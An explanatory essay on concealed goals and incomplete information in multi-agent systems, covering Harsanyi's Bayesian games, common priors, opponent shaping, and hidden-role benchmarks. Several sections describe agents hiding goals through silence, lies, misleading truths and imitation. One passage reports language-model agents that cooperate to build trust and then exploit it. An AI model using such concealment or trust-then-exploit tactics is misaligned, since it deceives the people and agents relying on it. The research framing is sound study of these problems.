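# Concealed goals and incomplete information in multi-agent systems

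## What it means for an agent to hide its goal

A small team maintains a piece of free software, and a newcomer offers to join. The newcomer writes competent code and answers messages politely. It may want the project to succeed, or it may work for a rival and want the project to fail, in which case it would behave the same way until somebody gave it access to the release server. The team has to accept or refuse the newcomer before it can tell which is true. The problem is the same whether the newcomer is a person or a program.

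Employers, diplomats and buyers of used cars all face versions of the problem of hidden goals. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has had tools for analyzing it since the 1960s. Researchers who build artificial agents face the problem whenever they ask those agents to cooperate. As Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Agenda*, an agent must not only cooperate well but also decide whom to cooperate with, which is hard when the others may have hidden goals.

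### Agents, goals and types

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes. People and firms are agents, and so are programs that learn from rewards. A language-model agent is a large language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, through tools or messages, towards an assigned goal.

A goal is what an agent is trying to bring about. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of how programs predict one another, says a goal can be either to reach a particular state of the environment, such as the software having shipped, or to optimise some objective function. Game theorists write the goal as a payoff function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Machine-learning researchers call this a reward function. Neither term implies selfishness, since an altruist's payoff function gives higher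 numbers to outcomes in which other people are better off.

Albrecht and Stone call goals common when they are identical for all agents. In chess, the players' goals are exactly opposed. Most real situations are between these extremes and are called mixed-motive, because the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The newcomer might sincerely want the software to succeed and also want its own module to replace somebody else's. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates survey drones whose primary objective is the team's exploration score and whose secondary objective is their individual payoff.

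The team does not know the newcomer's type, a term from the economist John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). In Harsanyi's model, each player belongs to one of several possible types, knows its own type and generally does not know anyone else's. A type includes everything private about a player, such as its resources and its beliefs about the others, but the goal matters most here. The newcomer has two possible types, builder and saboteur.

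A prior is the set of probabilities that a player assigns to the possible types before anyone acts. Suppose the team thinks the newcomer is a builder with probability 90% and a saboteur otherwise, and that a builder would add 10 to the project's value while a saboteur would do 40 in damage. Admitting the newcomer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average, so the team should do it. If the probability of a builder were below 80%, the team should refuse. The team can therefore act sensibly without knowing the newcomer's goal, provided it has some basis for the numbers. A common prior is one that all the players share. If this prior is common, the newcomer knows that the team sees a 10% chance that it is a saboteur.

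A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge. Similarly, every member of the software team might have privately worked out that the newcomer is a saboteur, while the newcomer keeps acting as a builder because it thinks nobody has noticed. They all know its goal, but the goal isn't common knowledge because the newcomer doesn't know that they know.

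### Complete information and perfect information

A game has complete information when every player's payoffs and options are common knowledge. It has perfect information when every player sees all earlier moves, including chance moves such as the deal of the cards. In a footnote to his 1967 paper, Harsanyi warned readers not to confuse complete information, which concerns the rules of the game, with perfect information, which concerns the moves so far.

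| Game | What a player does not know | Complete information? | Perfect information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Nothing about the position or the aim | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | The other players' cards | Yes | No |
| Sealed-bid auction | What the object is worth to the others, and what they bid | No | No |
| Werewolf | Which team the others are on | No | No |

Poker players know what their opponents want. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction also know roughly what the others want, which is to get the object at a low price, but they can only guess how much it is worth to each rival. More is hidden in Werewolf, a hidden-role game, in which players are privately assigned to teams. A few werewolves pretend to be villagers while the villagers try to vote them out, so a villager does not know whether another player wants her to win or to lose.

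Werewolf, in the last row, can also be classed with poker. Its rules state what each role wants, and a shuffled deck assigns the roles, so a game theorist can treat a role as another face-down card. Harsanyi's model handles unknown goals in general the same way. Werewolf remains among the games of incomplete information here because a player doesn't know what the others want.

The table has no game with perfect but incomplete information. An example would be a chess match in which one player may have taken a bribe to lose. The opponent sees every move but can still be wrong about that player's goal. Likewise, even if every line the software newcomer writes is public, others could still be wrong about its goal.

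Multi-agent papers often use "perfect information" to mean that goals are known, but the correct term is "complete information". Kopparapu and colleagues, for example, write that research on conflicting goals often proceeds "by assuming perfect information", and they contrast this with real life, where people can conceal their goals. The field has other slips like this. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, a post by the research group Agents Lab, criticizes papers that study games with a partly hidden state and cite for them a 1994 article by Michael Littman, which assumed that agents see every state and action. Below, "complete" always refers to goals and options, and "perfect" always refers to moves.

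### Other things an agent can hide

An agent can hide more than its goal. Harsanyi listed three things a player may not know about a game: what physical outcome a given set of actions will produce, how much the players value each outcome, and which actions are available to each player. These correspond to facts, goals and abilities.

The same ignorance can be classified in more than one way. In Harsanyi's example, an army does not know how many guns the enemy has. One can describe this as ignorance of a fact (how much destruction follows if the enemy fires half its guns) or of an ability (whether the enemy can fire a thousand guns at all). Harsanyi's model represents all such ignorance as unknown payoffs. It treats an action that a player cannot take as equivalent to one with a payoff so bad that the player would never choose it.

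That is convenient for proofs, but it drops a distinction the software team needs. The team can test whether the newcomer has the skill for the job, but a skilled saboteur will pass. It can also audit the code for a security hole that the newcomer knows about and has not mentioned. Neither check reveals the newcomer's goal. Economists partly group these cases under the term adverse selection, which *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) borrows for private information about an agent's type that exists before anyone delegates work to it and that the delegating party cannot observe. The term covers both an unskilled hire and a hostile one.

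Some recent work on concealment concerns facts or beliefs more than goals. In the drone example, one drone sees the full map of target values and passes targets on to a second drone that relies on its messages. The experimenters check whether the first drone suppresses or distorts what it knows. Its individual payoff would give it a motive to hide the map. In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025), an attacker plans a route using a simplified internal picture of the terrain. The defender already knows the attacker is hostile and tries to infer that picture to decide where to put barriers. In simulation, the attacker did better when it concealed the picture.

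A hidden plan is different from a hidden goal. Each chess player knows that the other wants to win but does not know the other's next five moves. Plans are also less durable than goals. If the team discovers that the newcomer's plan would corrupt Friday's release and cancels the release, a saboteur will look for another way to do damage, but a builder who made a mistake will not.

### Concealed or merely undisclosed

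An agent conceals its goal when it acts or speaks to keep others from learning it. If the agent has not stated its goal because nobody asked, the goal is undisclosed rather than concealed.

On the first day the two cases look alike to the team, and the calculation with 90% and 80% gives the same result. Over time, an agent with an undisclosed goal reveals it through its ordinary behaviour. An agent that conceals its goal chooses its behaviour partly to reveal little, so a longer record may not help. According to Albrecht and Stone, most existing methods for inferring an agent's goal and plan assume that the agent is unaware of the observer, a setting called keyhole plan recognition. This assumption is reasonable when a goal is only undisclosed, but poor when the agent is concealing it.

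Concealment also separates this subject from ordinary uncertainty. A robot that does not know how slippery a floor is can find out by walking on it, and checking does not change how slippery the floor is. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which compares game theory with reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), finds that the two fields treat such unknowns in the same way, with one exception. An agent may wish to conceal its type, and a problem with a single agent has no equivalent.

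Concealing is broader than deceiving. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, the philosopher Carson defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and distinguishes it from withholding information. A newcomer who replies "I would rather not discuss my other work" is concealing something without deceiving anyone.

### Silence, false statements and imitation

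The easiest way for an agent to hide its goal is to say nothing about it. Silence is also the hardest to classify from outside, because an agent that stays quiet on purpose produces the same transcript as one that never thought to mention its goal. Asking a direct question helps, because the agent must then answer, refuse or lie.

The second way is to say something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. A saboteur could lie by saying, "I have no connection with your competitors." Such a claim is often cheap talk, a message that doesn't itself change the sender's payoff and binds no one, so a builder and a saboteur can both make it. A saboteur may also be able to mislead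 without saying anything false. In an example from the same entry, a woman's boyfriend asks if she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She answers that the man has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call a misleading truth like this a palter, and checking each sentence for accuracy would miss it.

An agent can also hide its goal by imitating an agent with a different goal. It can do this without saying anything, as in the encyclopedia's example of wearing a police uniform without being a police officer. Work on deceptive path planning studies a simple physical version. Suppose a guard is watching a courtyard with two doors. A walker who goes straight to the left-hand door reveals the destination within a few steps. The walker can instead keep to the middle, which fits either door, or start towards the right-hand door and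 turn late. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) describes deceptive paths as departures from the best route that use ambiguity, exaggeration or movement aligned with a false goal.

Imitation can be difficult. In the game *Hidden Agenda*, four Crewmates collect fuel for their ship while one Impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam, and the Crewmates can vote a suspect out. Kopparapu and colleagues trained one program as the Impostor against the same four opponents in every game, shuffling the avatar colours each time. Any habit of its own could give the Impostor away, so it had to learn to move like a Crewmate, idiosyncrasies included, while still hindering the others.

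Deception researchers also use an older division, which cuts across these methods. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) summarises the theory of the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who held that the only ways to distort someone's picture of reality are "showing the false" and "hiding the true". *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023) classes a lie as showing the false and a lie of omission as hiding the true, although the traditional philosophical definition of lying excludes omissions because they contain no statement. Imitation usually involves both, as when the saboteur appears to work as diligently as a builder while hiding the damage it intends to do.

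Game theorists say that different types pool when they behave alike, so that their behaviour reveals nothing about which is which, and separate when their behaviour distinguishes them. If a saboteur would have written the same month of good code as a builder, that month leaves the team's 90% estimate unchanged. The saboteur cannot keep this up forever, though, because one that never does any damage is, for the team's purposes, a builder.

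How much the team should trust good behaviour depends on how often saboteurs imitate builders, but whether imitation benefits a saboteur depends on how much the team trusts good behaviour. Game theorists handle this circular dependence by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium has to include every player's strategy because, as Agents Lab notes, one agent's return usually depends on what the others do, so "maximise your own return" does not by itself define a solution.

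An equilibrium can exist, and be easy to find, even when no player knows the others' payoffs. The lecture notes *Bayesian Games* work through a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth 100 to you. Bidding 120 instead of 100 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 100 and 120, and then you pay more than the object is worth to you. Bidding 80 changes it only if the best rival bid is between 80 and 100, and then you lose an object you could have bought for less than it is worth to you. So every bidder bids what the object is worth to her. Valuations are private until the bids go in, and under this rule no bidder gains by disguising hers.

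## How multi-agent research comes to treat goals as known

The software team knows that it doesn't know the newcomer's goal, but Kopparapu and colleagues complain in one sentence of their introduction that researchers often avoid this difficulty by assuming that goals are known. They cite no survey to support "often". The sentence's only reference is to Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*, a Chinese military treatise from the fifth century BCE, which they cite to show that people conceal their goals.

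Researchers nearly always know the agents' goals because they write the reward functions, but the agents they train often don't know one another's. Multi-agent research comes to treat goals as known in at least four ways.

### One reward for all agents

The simplest way to treat goals as known is to give every agent the same reward. The usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents each see part of an environment and choose an action, after which the environment changes and they all receive the same reward. For example, a group of warehouse robots might all receive one point whenever any of them delivers a shelf. Information is imperfect because a robot may not know where the others are, but it is complete because the robot can't be wrong about what they want when they all share its reward. The model therefore can't represent a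 robot with a different goal, such as making the shelves arrive late.

Researchers often have a practical reason for this choice. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) explains that it can be hard to define a separate reward for each agent, because it isn't easy to tell how much each one contributed, while scoring the joint result is trivial.

Players also know each other's goals in a two-player zero-sum game. The payoffs always add up to zero, so a player who knows her own payoff can change its sign to get her opponent's. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) said that most work on multi-agent learning with deep neural networks was either fully cooperative or zero-sum, and that progress is easier to evaluate in those settings.

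Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) measured part of this in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by how far the agents' interests conflict, then compared how often different fields cite each kind. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. As the researchers acknowledge, the keywords are a rough proxy, and the analysis doesn't measure whether agents know each other's goals. It is still better evidence than a reference to Sun Tzu. Three of the researchers also co-wrote the *Hidden Agenda* paper, which cites *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a different point, one sentence before the complaint.

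### Published payoff tables

In a social dilemma, each agent does better by acting selfishly, but they all do worse if everyone acts selfishly. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. These are the payoffs in *LOQA* (2024), which proposes a learning method for such games, with the agent's own payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
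| **Agent defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting gives a player 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. Both players therefore defect and get −2 each, although both would have got −1 if they had cooperated.

Anyone who reads the table knows what both players want. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) lists the repeated version of this game, alongside Pong and predator games, among its examples of the games most studies in the field use. Researchers have since used such games with language models. The experiments in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and repeated matching pennies.

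Dafoe and colleagues contrast the Prisoner's Dilemma, where knowing the other player's goal doesn't resolve the dilemma, with a game in which that knowledge is all the players need. Two researchers, here called Ruth and Carl, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Carl prefers C whatever Ruth does. Ruth doesn't mind which problem she works on as long as Carl works on it too, so she gets 1 if they match. If they don't, she gets −0.1 for choosing C or 0 for choosing D. If p is the probability that Carl chooses C, her expected payoff is 1.1p − 0.1 from C and 1 − p from D, so she should choose C only if p is above about 52%. If she doubts Carl's interest in C, she may choose D and end up working alone, which gives her 0 and Carl 0.5. If she knows what Carl wants, they both choose C and get 1 each.

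An experimenter who prints the payoff table at the start solves Ruth and Carl's problem but not the Prisoner's Dilemma, which remains even when both players know the payoffs.

### The same co-players in every game

An agent can also act as though it knows its co-players' goals without being shown a payoff. If it trains for millions of games with the same co-players, and each one's goal stays fixed, it can learn responses that suit those goals by adapting to the co-players' habits, without representing the goals themselves.

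*Hidden Agenda* is partly open to its own criticism, since its programs never changed roles. A Crewmate didn't know which avatar was the Impostor in a given game, but it faced the same single saboteur throughout training. One of the two agent designs also used the players' true roles as training data, though not when choosing actions.

Such training works less well when the partners change. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction. These drivers differed from the autonomous vehicles more in style than in goals. An agent adapted to one set of partners would probably find a new goal at least as hard to handle as a new style.

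### Learning rules that use the other agent's reward

The fourth and most explicit way appears in opponent shaping, where an agent takes into account that the others are learning too and tries to influence what they learn. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine how two agents behave, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total rewards they can expect. An ordinary learner treats the other agent as fixed and changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead, where

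Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

is the step the other agent would take to improve its own reward, and η is the size of that step. This step depends on θ₁, so agent 1 can choose behaviour that leads agent 2 to learn something useful to agent 1. In practice, LOLA adds a term to the ordinary update that is proportional to

(∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first factor measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's behaviour changes, and the second measures how agent 1's behaviour affects the direction in which agent 2 learns.

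In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting, for an average reward of about −2. Two LOLA agents, which use the extra term, learned to cooperate by playing tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move.

But agent 1 needs V₂, the other agent's goal, to compute the second factor. Foerster and colleagues did consider an agent that cannot see θ₂ and estimates it from the opponent's actions, but the learning rule still uses the opponent's actual rewards. If agent 2 secretly wanted the opposite of what agent 1 assumed, the true V₂ would be the assumed one with its sign reversed. The extra term that agent 1 computed would then have the wrong sign, and agent 1 would push agent 2's learning in the wrong direction.

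Some later methods keep this requirement. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a formula that multiplies an agent's own past advantages by the other players' current ones. An advantage is how much better an action is for a player than that player's average action, so calculating the others' advantages requires information about their rewards. But *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), which compares the information that different methods need about the opponent, lists one that needs only the states, both sides' actions and the agent's own rewards.

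### Whose assumption it is

Many trained agents are independent learners, which learn from their own rewards and never see anyone else's. According to the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), game theorists normally assume that every agent knows every reward function, while researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning normally assume that agents don't know the others' reward functions and know their own only through the rewards they receive. The textbook calls this incomplete information, a term it takes from Harsanyi. The exceptions it gives are algorithms for zero-sum and common-reward games, which use the known relation between the agents' rewards.

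An independent learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma never sees the payoff table. The researcher chose the rewards and decided which action to call cooperation. She then interprets the results by assuming that each agent wants what she rewarded it for, an assumption the agents themselves often don't make.

This only partly answers the criticism, because an agent can fail to see a goal without reasoning about what it might be. An independent learner has no list of types and no prior. It treats the other agents, as Foerster and colleagues put it, as a static part of the environment. A software team that worked like this would admit newcomers until the average result became bad and then start refusing them, without considering that one of them might be a saboteur. It would also have no reason to check whether a newcomer's good behaviour was faked.

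Albrecht and colleagues add that game theorists have extensively studied who knows whose rewards, and who knows that they know, but these questions have played a smaller part in multi-agent reinforcement learning. This observation supports Kopparapu and colleagues better than any source they cite.

### Research that leaves goals unknown

Some fields have never treated goals as known. Much of auction theory consists of finding rules under which bidders do best by bidding honestly. By the early 1990s, researchers in automated negotiation were studying agents that lie about what they want. Interactive POMDPs, a family of planning models from the 2000s, give an agent beliefs about what the other agents believe and want. Researchers had also studied hidden-role games before *Hidden Agenda*, and Kopparapu and colleagues cite six earlier studies of artificial agents in them.

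These exceptions are old, but they haven't become the default in deep reinforcement learning. The common models in the survey by Wong and colleagues are Markov games (in which the agents' joint actions move the environment from state to state), team Markov games, Dec-POMDPs, partially observable Markov games and games played in turns. The information hidden in these models, if any, is usually the state of the environment or an earlier move. Huh and Mohapatra's section on game models has only one sentence on Bayesian games.

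Recent benchmarks for language models have started to include hidden goals, usually as the hardest case. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 24 mixed-motive games in four levels. The first three levels cover one-off choices between two players, repeated games and group dilemmas, and only the fourth adds private information and hidden roles. All eleven language models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average behaviour scores 3.8 to 7.7 points lower on the fourth level than on the third. Hidden roles may be part of the reason, but the fourth level also relies more on language and uses different games, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of hidden goals alone.

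Opponent shaping is moving in the same direction. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method that influences other agents' beliefs. Depending on the reward, the agent learns to encourage cooperation, conceal something or cause confusion. The method's performance in the richer hidden-role games was sensitive to technical details of the training.

The word "often" therefore seems to fit the games researchers choose, though nobody in this literature appears to have counted them. It does not accurately describe what the trained agents know.

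### The case for known goals

Known goals let a researcher study incentives separately from misunderstandings. If two agents know each other's payoffs and still fail to cooperate, the cause can't be a mistake about those payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues stress that cooperation can fail even when nobody lacks information, because the players can't make credible promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player could solve the problem by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does. If the experimenter also hid the payoffs, she couldn't tell whether an agent defected because defecting gave it a higher payoff or because it thought its partner was a saboteur. Dafoe and colleagues concede that the two kinds of problem are often intertwined in practice, but they think separating them is useful for theory, which seems right.

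Known goals also make results comparable. In the table above, mutual cooperation scores −1 per round and mutual defection scores −2, so a new learning method's score is easy to interpret. Two-player zero-sum games are even more convenient because an optimal strategy has a guaranteed worst case, and a computer can find it efficiently when the game is small enough to write out as a table. Xie and colleagues built their benchmark from classic games for similar reasons, and because researchers have tested people on many of them.

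When goals are hidden, a program's score also depends on the prior. In the software example, admitting a newcomer is worth 5 on average if 90% of newcomers are builders, but 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10 if only 60% are. A program that admits everybody would look sensible in a lab that assumed 90% and terrible in one that assumed 60%. The labs could agree on a number, but they would need a reason to think it was realistic.

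Work on simple settings can also lead to progress in other settings. Dafoe and colleagues point out that counterfactual regret minimization, a technique developed for poker, later improved algorithms for mixed-motive games.

Finally, in some systems the goals really are known. A company that programs every robot in its warehouse doesn't need to model them as possible saboteurs, and doing so would waste computing power. Albrecht and colleagues note that researchers usually assume a fixed number of agents, which suits a closed warehouse. The assumption of known goals becomes less reliable if another company's robots come in, or if training has given a robot a goal its designer didn't intend. Dafoe and colleagues leave the second problem to research on AI alignment and take the agents' basic preferences as given.

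### What the results can and cannot support

Some conclusions don't depend on knowing the other side's goal. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better for an agent whatever the other player does, and the agent can work this out from its own payoffs alone. The LOLA experiments are also sound evidence that self-interested learners can come to cooperate, but not that LOLA's learning rule would work on an opponent whose rewards the agent had to guess.

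Experiments with published payoffs can reveal very little about concealment. If every agent's goal is known, none has a reason to hide it, so honest behaviour in such a game doesn't show that an agent would be honest elsewhere. When the agents are language models, there is also no guarantee that they are trying to maximise their scores, even if the prompt includes the payoff table. Xie and colleagues warn that an agent may build trust by cooperating for several rounds and then exploit it. They found cases of cooperative behaviour alongside opportunistic reasoning, which an experimenter would miss by recording only how often the agents cooperated.

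Agents can sometimes do better when they know less, so results that assume known goals aren't necessarily a best case. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. If both players know the number, know that the other knows it, and so on far enough, they can reason backwards from the last round and will defect from the start. If this chain of knowledge stops earlier, the backward reasoning can't reach the first round, and they may still cooperate. The missing knowledge in this example concerns the length of the game, not the players' goals. *The role of information structures in game-theoretic multi-agent learning* (Li, Zhao and Zhu, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about learning, using a thought experiment in which an agent with more information doesn't necessarily learn better. Assuming known goals can therefore make cooperation look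 easier or harder than it is, and researchers need to model the game with the uncertainty about goals included to find out which.

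## Theory: how games represent unknown goals

Before 1967, game theorists had no general way to represent uncertainty about goals in a game. According to his biography on the economics website Econlib, Harsanyi started from the work of John Nash, who had focused on games in which players knew each other's preferences. Harsanyi thought the theory had made little progress beyond such games because uncertainty about goals seemed to lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs.

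### The regress of beliefs

Suppose the software team and the newcomer don't know each other's payoffs. The team's decision depends on what it thinks the newcomer wants, which Harsanyi called a first-order expectation. But the newcomer's behaviour depends partly on what it thinks the team wants, so the team also needs a second-order expectation, a belief about what the newcomer thinks the team wants. The newcomer has the same problem, so the team also needs a belief about what the newcomer thinks the team thinks the newcomer wants, and so on.

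These beliefs quickly become hard to write down. A first-order expectation is a probability distribution over payoff functions, and a second-order expectation is a probability distribution over those distributions. The number of expectations also grows with the number of players. In a group of five, each player has four first-order expectations and sixteen second-order ones. Harsanyi acknowledged that Robert Aumann had shown how to define these distributions properly, but he considered any model built from them "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

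### Harsanyi's lottery

Harsanyi's solution was to replace the original game with one that begins with a lottery:

1. The modeller lists the possible types of each player, which cover its private information as well as its goal.
2. Chance draws a type for every player from the common prior.
3. Each player sees its own type and nobody else's.
4. The players act and receive payoffs that depend on their actions and their types.

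In the new game, a chance move determines the newcomer's goal, and the team does not see the result. Everybody knows the odds of each result, so the game has complete but imperfect information, and the standard methods of game theory apply to it.

To see what happens to the regress, suppose that one newcomer in ten is a saboteur. A former colleague warns the team about half of the saboteurs and never about a builder. The lottery then has these probabilities:

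| | Team has no warning | Team has a warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer is a builder** | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Newcomer is a saboteur** | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A team with no warning calculates a probability of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%, that the newcomer is a saboteur. A saboteur knows there is an even chance that the team has a warning, so it thinks the team is equally likely to be certain that the newcomer is a saboteur or about 95% sure that the newcomer is a builder. A team with a warning knows that the saboteur thinks this. Beliefs at every further level can be calculated from the same four numbers.

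The lottery is usually a fiction. Harsanyi admitted that it is unrealistic to model a player as having no goal until chance assigns one. He also gave a more natural reading, in which chance draws the player from a population of possible players with different goals. This fits the software team fairly well, since a stranger who offers to join does come from some population of strangers. On either reading, Harsanyi had to assume that players treat their subjective probabilities exactly as they would treat the known odds of a lottery.

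### The condition for an equilibrium

Harsanyi's new game, now called a Bayesian game, has five parts, (N, A, T, u, p):

- N is the set of players.
- A contains a set of actions Aᵢ for each player i.
- T contains a set of types Tᵢ for each player i.
- u contains a payoff function uᵢ(a, t) for each player i, which depends on everybody's actions a and everybody's types t.
- p is the common prior, which gives the probability of every combination of types.

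A strategy sᵢ specifies an action for every type that player i could have. Once player i sees its own type tᵢ, it works out the probabilities of the other players' types, written t₋ᵢ, by Bayes' rule:

p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = p(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) / Σ p(tᵢ, t′₋ᵢ),

where the sum covers every combination t′₋ᵢ that the others could have. This is the calculation that gave the team with no warning its 5%.

The strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every player i, every type tᵢ that can occur and every alternative action aᵢ,

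Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t) ≥ Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t),

where both sums run over t₋ᵢ. The left side is what type tᵢ expects from following its strategy, and the right side is what it expects from switching to aᵢ while everyone else carries on as before. In an equilibrium, no type of any player gains by switching.

A strategy has to cover even the types a player doesn't have, because the other players don't know which type they face. In the software example, even when the team faces a saboteur, it can't judge what to conclude from a month of good code without some idea of what a builder would have done. The economist Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi treating every type as a separate player and letting chance decide which of them take part. The simplest version of the software example would then have three players: the team, the builder and the saboteur.

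Nash had already proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Harsanyi's new game is an ordinary game, so the proof applies to it too.

### A newcomer with two possible goals

A hidden goal can lower an agent's payoff. For example, an agent might choose between working alone, for a payoff of 1, and working with a newcomer whose goal it doesn't know. Working together gives the agent 3 if the newcomer shares its goal and −5 if the newcomer is a saboteur. A newcomer that shares the goal always prefers to help, and a saboteur always prefers to do damage. The agent has one type, the newcomer has two, and the common prior is a single number q, the probability that the newcomer shares the agent's goal.

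The newcomer's type determines its behaviour, so only the agent has a decision to make. Partnering has an expected payoff of 3q − 5(1 − q) = 8q − 5, which is more than 1 only if q is above 0.75.

Suppose q is 0.6. If goals were visible, the agent would partner with the 60% who share its goal and work alone the rest of the time, for an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. An analyst who assumes that goals are known would predict this figure. But the agent can't see goals, and partnering with everyone yields an average of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, so it does best by always working alone, which yields 1.

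| Probability of a shared goal | Average if goals are visible | Best attainable if goals are hidden | Average if the agent presumes a shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 | −2.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The analyst and the agent make different mistakes. The analyst overestimates the payoff by 2q when q is below 0.75 and by 6(1 − q) when it is above. This error is largest, at 1.5, when q is 0.75 and the agent is indifferent between partnering and not partnering, and it shrinks to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. An agent that presumes a shared goal loses nothing when q is above 0.75, because it would have partnered anyway. When q is 0.6, the presumption lowers its payoff by 1.2.

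The newcomers that share the goal also lose at 0.6, since the agent turns every newcomer away. Announcing their goal wouldn't help, since it would be cheap talk. A trial period might help, depending on how much a saboteur would lose by behaving well.

### Whether hidden goals need a new theory

Harsanyi's construction is the strongest reason to think that hidden goals don't need a new theory, even though multi-agent research often assumes known goals. Silence, false statements and imitation are moves in the game he constructs, and the equilibrium condition applies to them as it does to any other move. Methods for poker also carry over in principle to Werewolf. If existing theory is enough, researchers who assumed known goals left out a part of game theory that has been available for more than half a century.

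This reply works if somebody can supply what the lottery needs, which is a list of possible goals and a common prior.

Listing the possible types is harder than the example suggests. If a project could turn out in ten ways, there are 3,628,800 ways to rank the outcomes from best to worst, even ignoring how much better each is than the next. Harsanyi's model allows infinitely many types, but modellers usually pick a few to keep the model solvable. Suppose the team considers only builders and saboteurs, and the newcomer is neither. It writes good code to get access to the project's servers, which it plans to use for mining cryptocurrency. Months of good work will make the team almost certain that the newcomer is a builder. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because it never raises a probability that starts at zero. The team could add a type called "something else", but it would then have to specify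 how that type behaves.

The common prior is the stronger requirement, since it means that all players start with the same probabilities for each other's possible goals. In Werewolf, these probabilities come from the known mix of role cards in the deck. A large software project might estimate them from its records of past newcomers. But nobody has such records for a new kind of agent, so two sensible teams could start from different probabilities, and the newcomer could be wrong about both teams' estimates.

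Assuming a common prior is stronger than assuming that each player has some prior. If two players have two possible types each, their beliefs consist of four probabilities, one for each type's belief about the other player's type. A common prior over the four combinations of types has only three free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Four beliefs chosen independently will therefore almost never fit a common prior.

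Harsanyi called a game consistent if one basic probability distribution could produce all the players' beliefs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), he argued that analysts should use a consistent model unless they have a special reason not to, though he showed that his theory could extend to inconsistent games. His advice is reasonable for players with similar experience but weaker for strangers, among whom hidden goals matter most.

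### Belief hierarchies

A small table of Harsanyi's types generates some infinite chains of beliefs, but one could also worry that real players hold others that no set of types could represent.

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir largely settled this question in 1985. They started from the chains that Harsanyi had avoided, now called belief hierarchies. A player's hierarchy consists of its beliefs about the payoffs, its beliefs about the others' beliefs about the payoffs, and so on without end. Mertens and Zamir required the levels to be consistent. For example, if the team is 90% sure that the newcomer is a builder, its second-level belief can't imply 60%. They showed that, under mild technical conditions, all the consistent hierarchies form a single space, and that each one works as a type because it determines a probability distribution over the payoffs and the other players' hierarchies.

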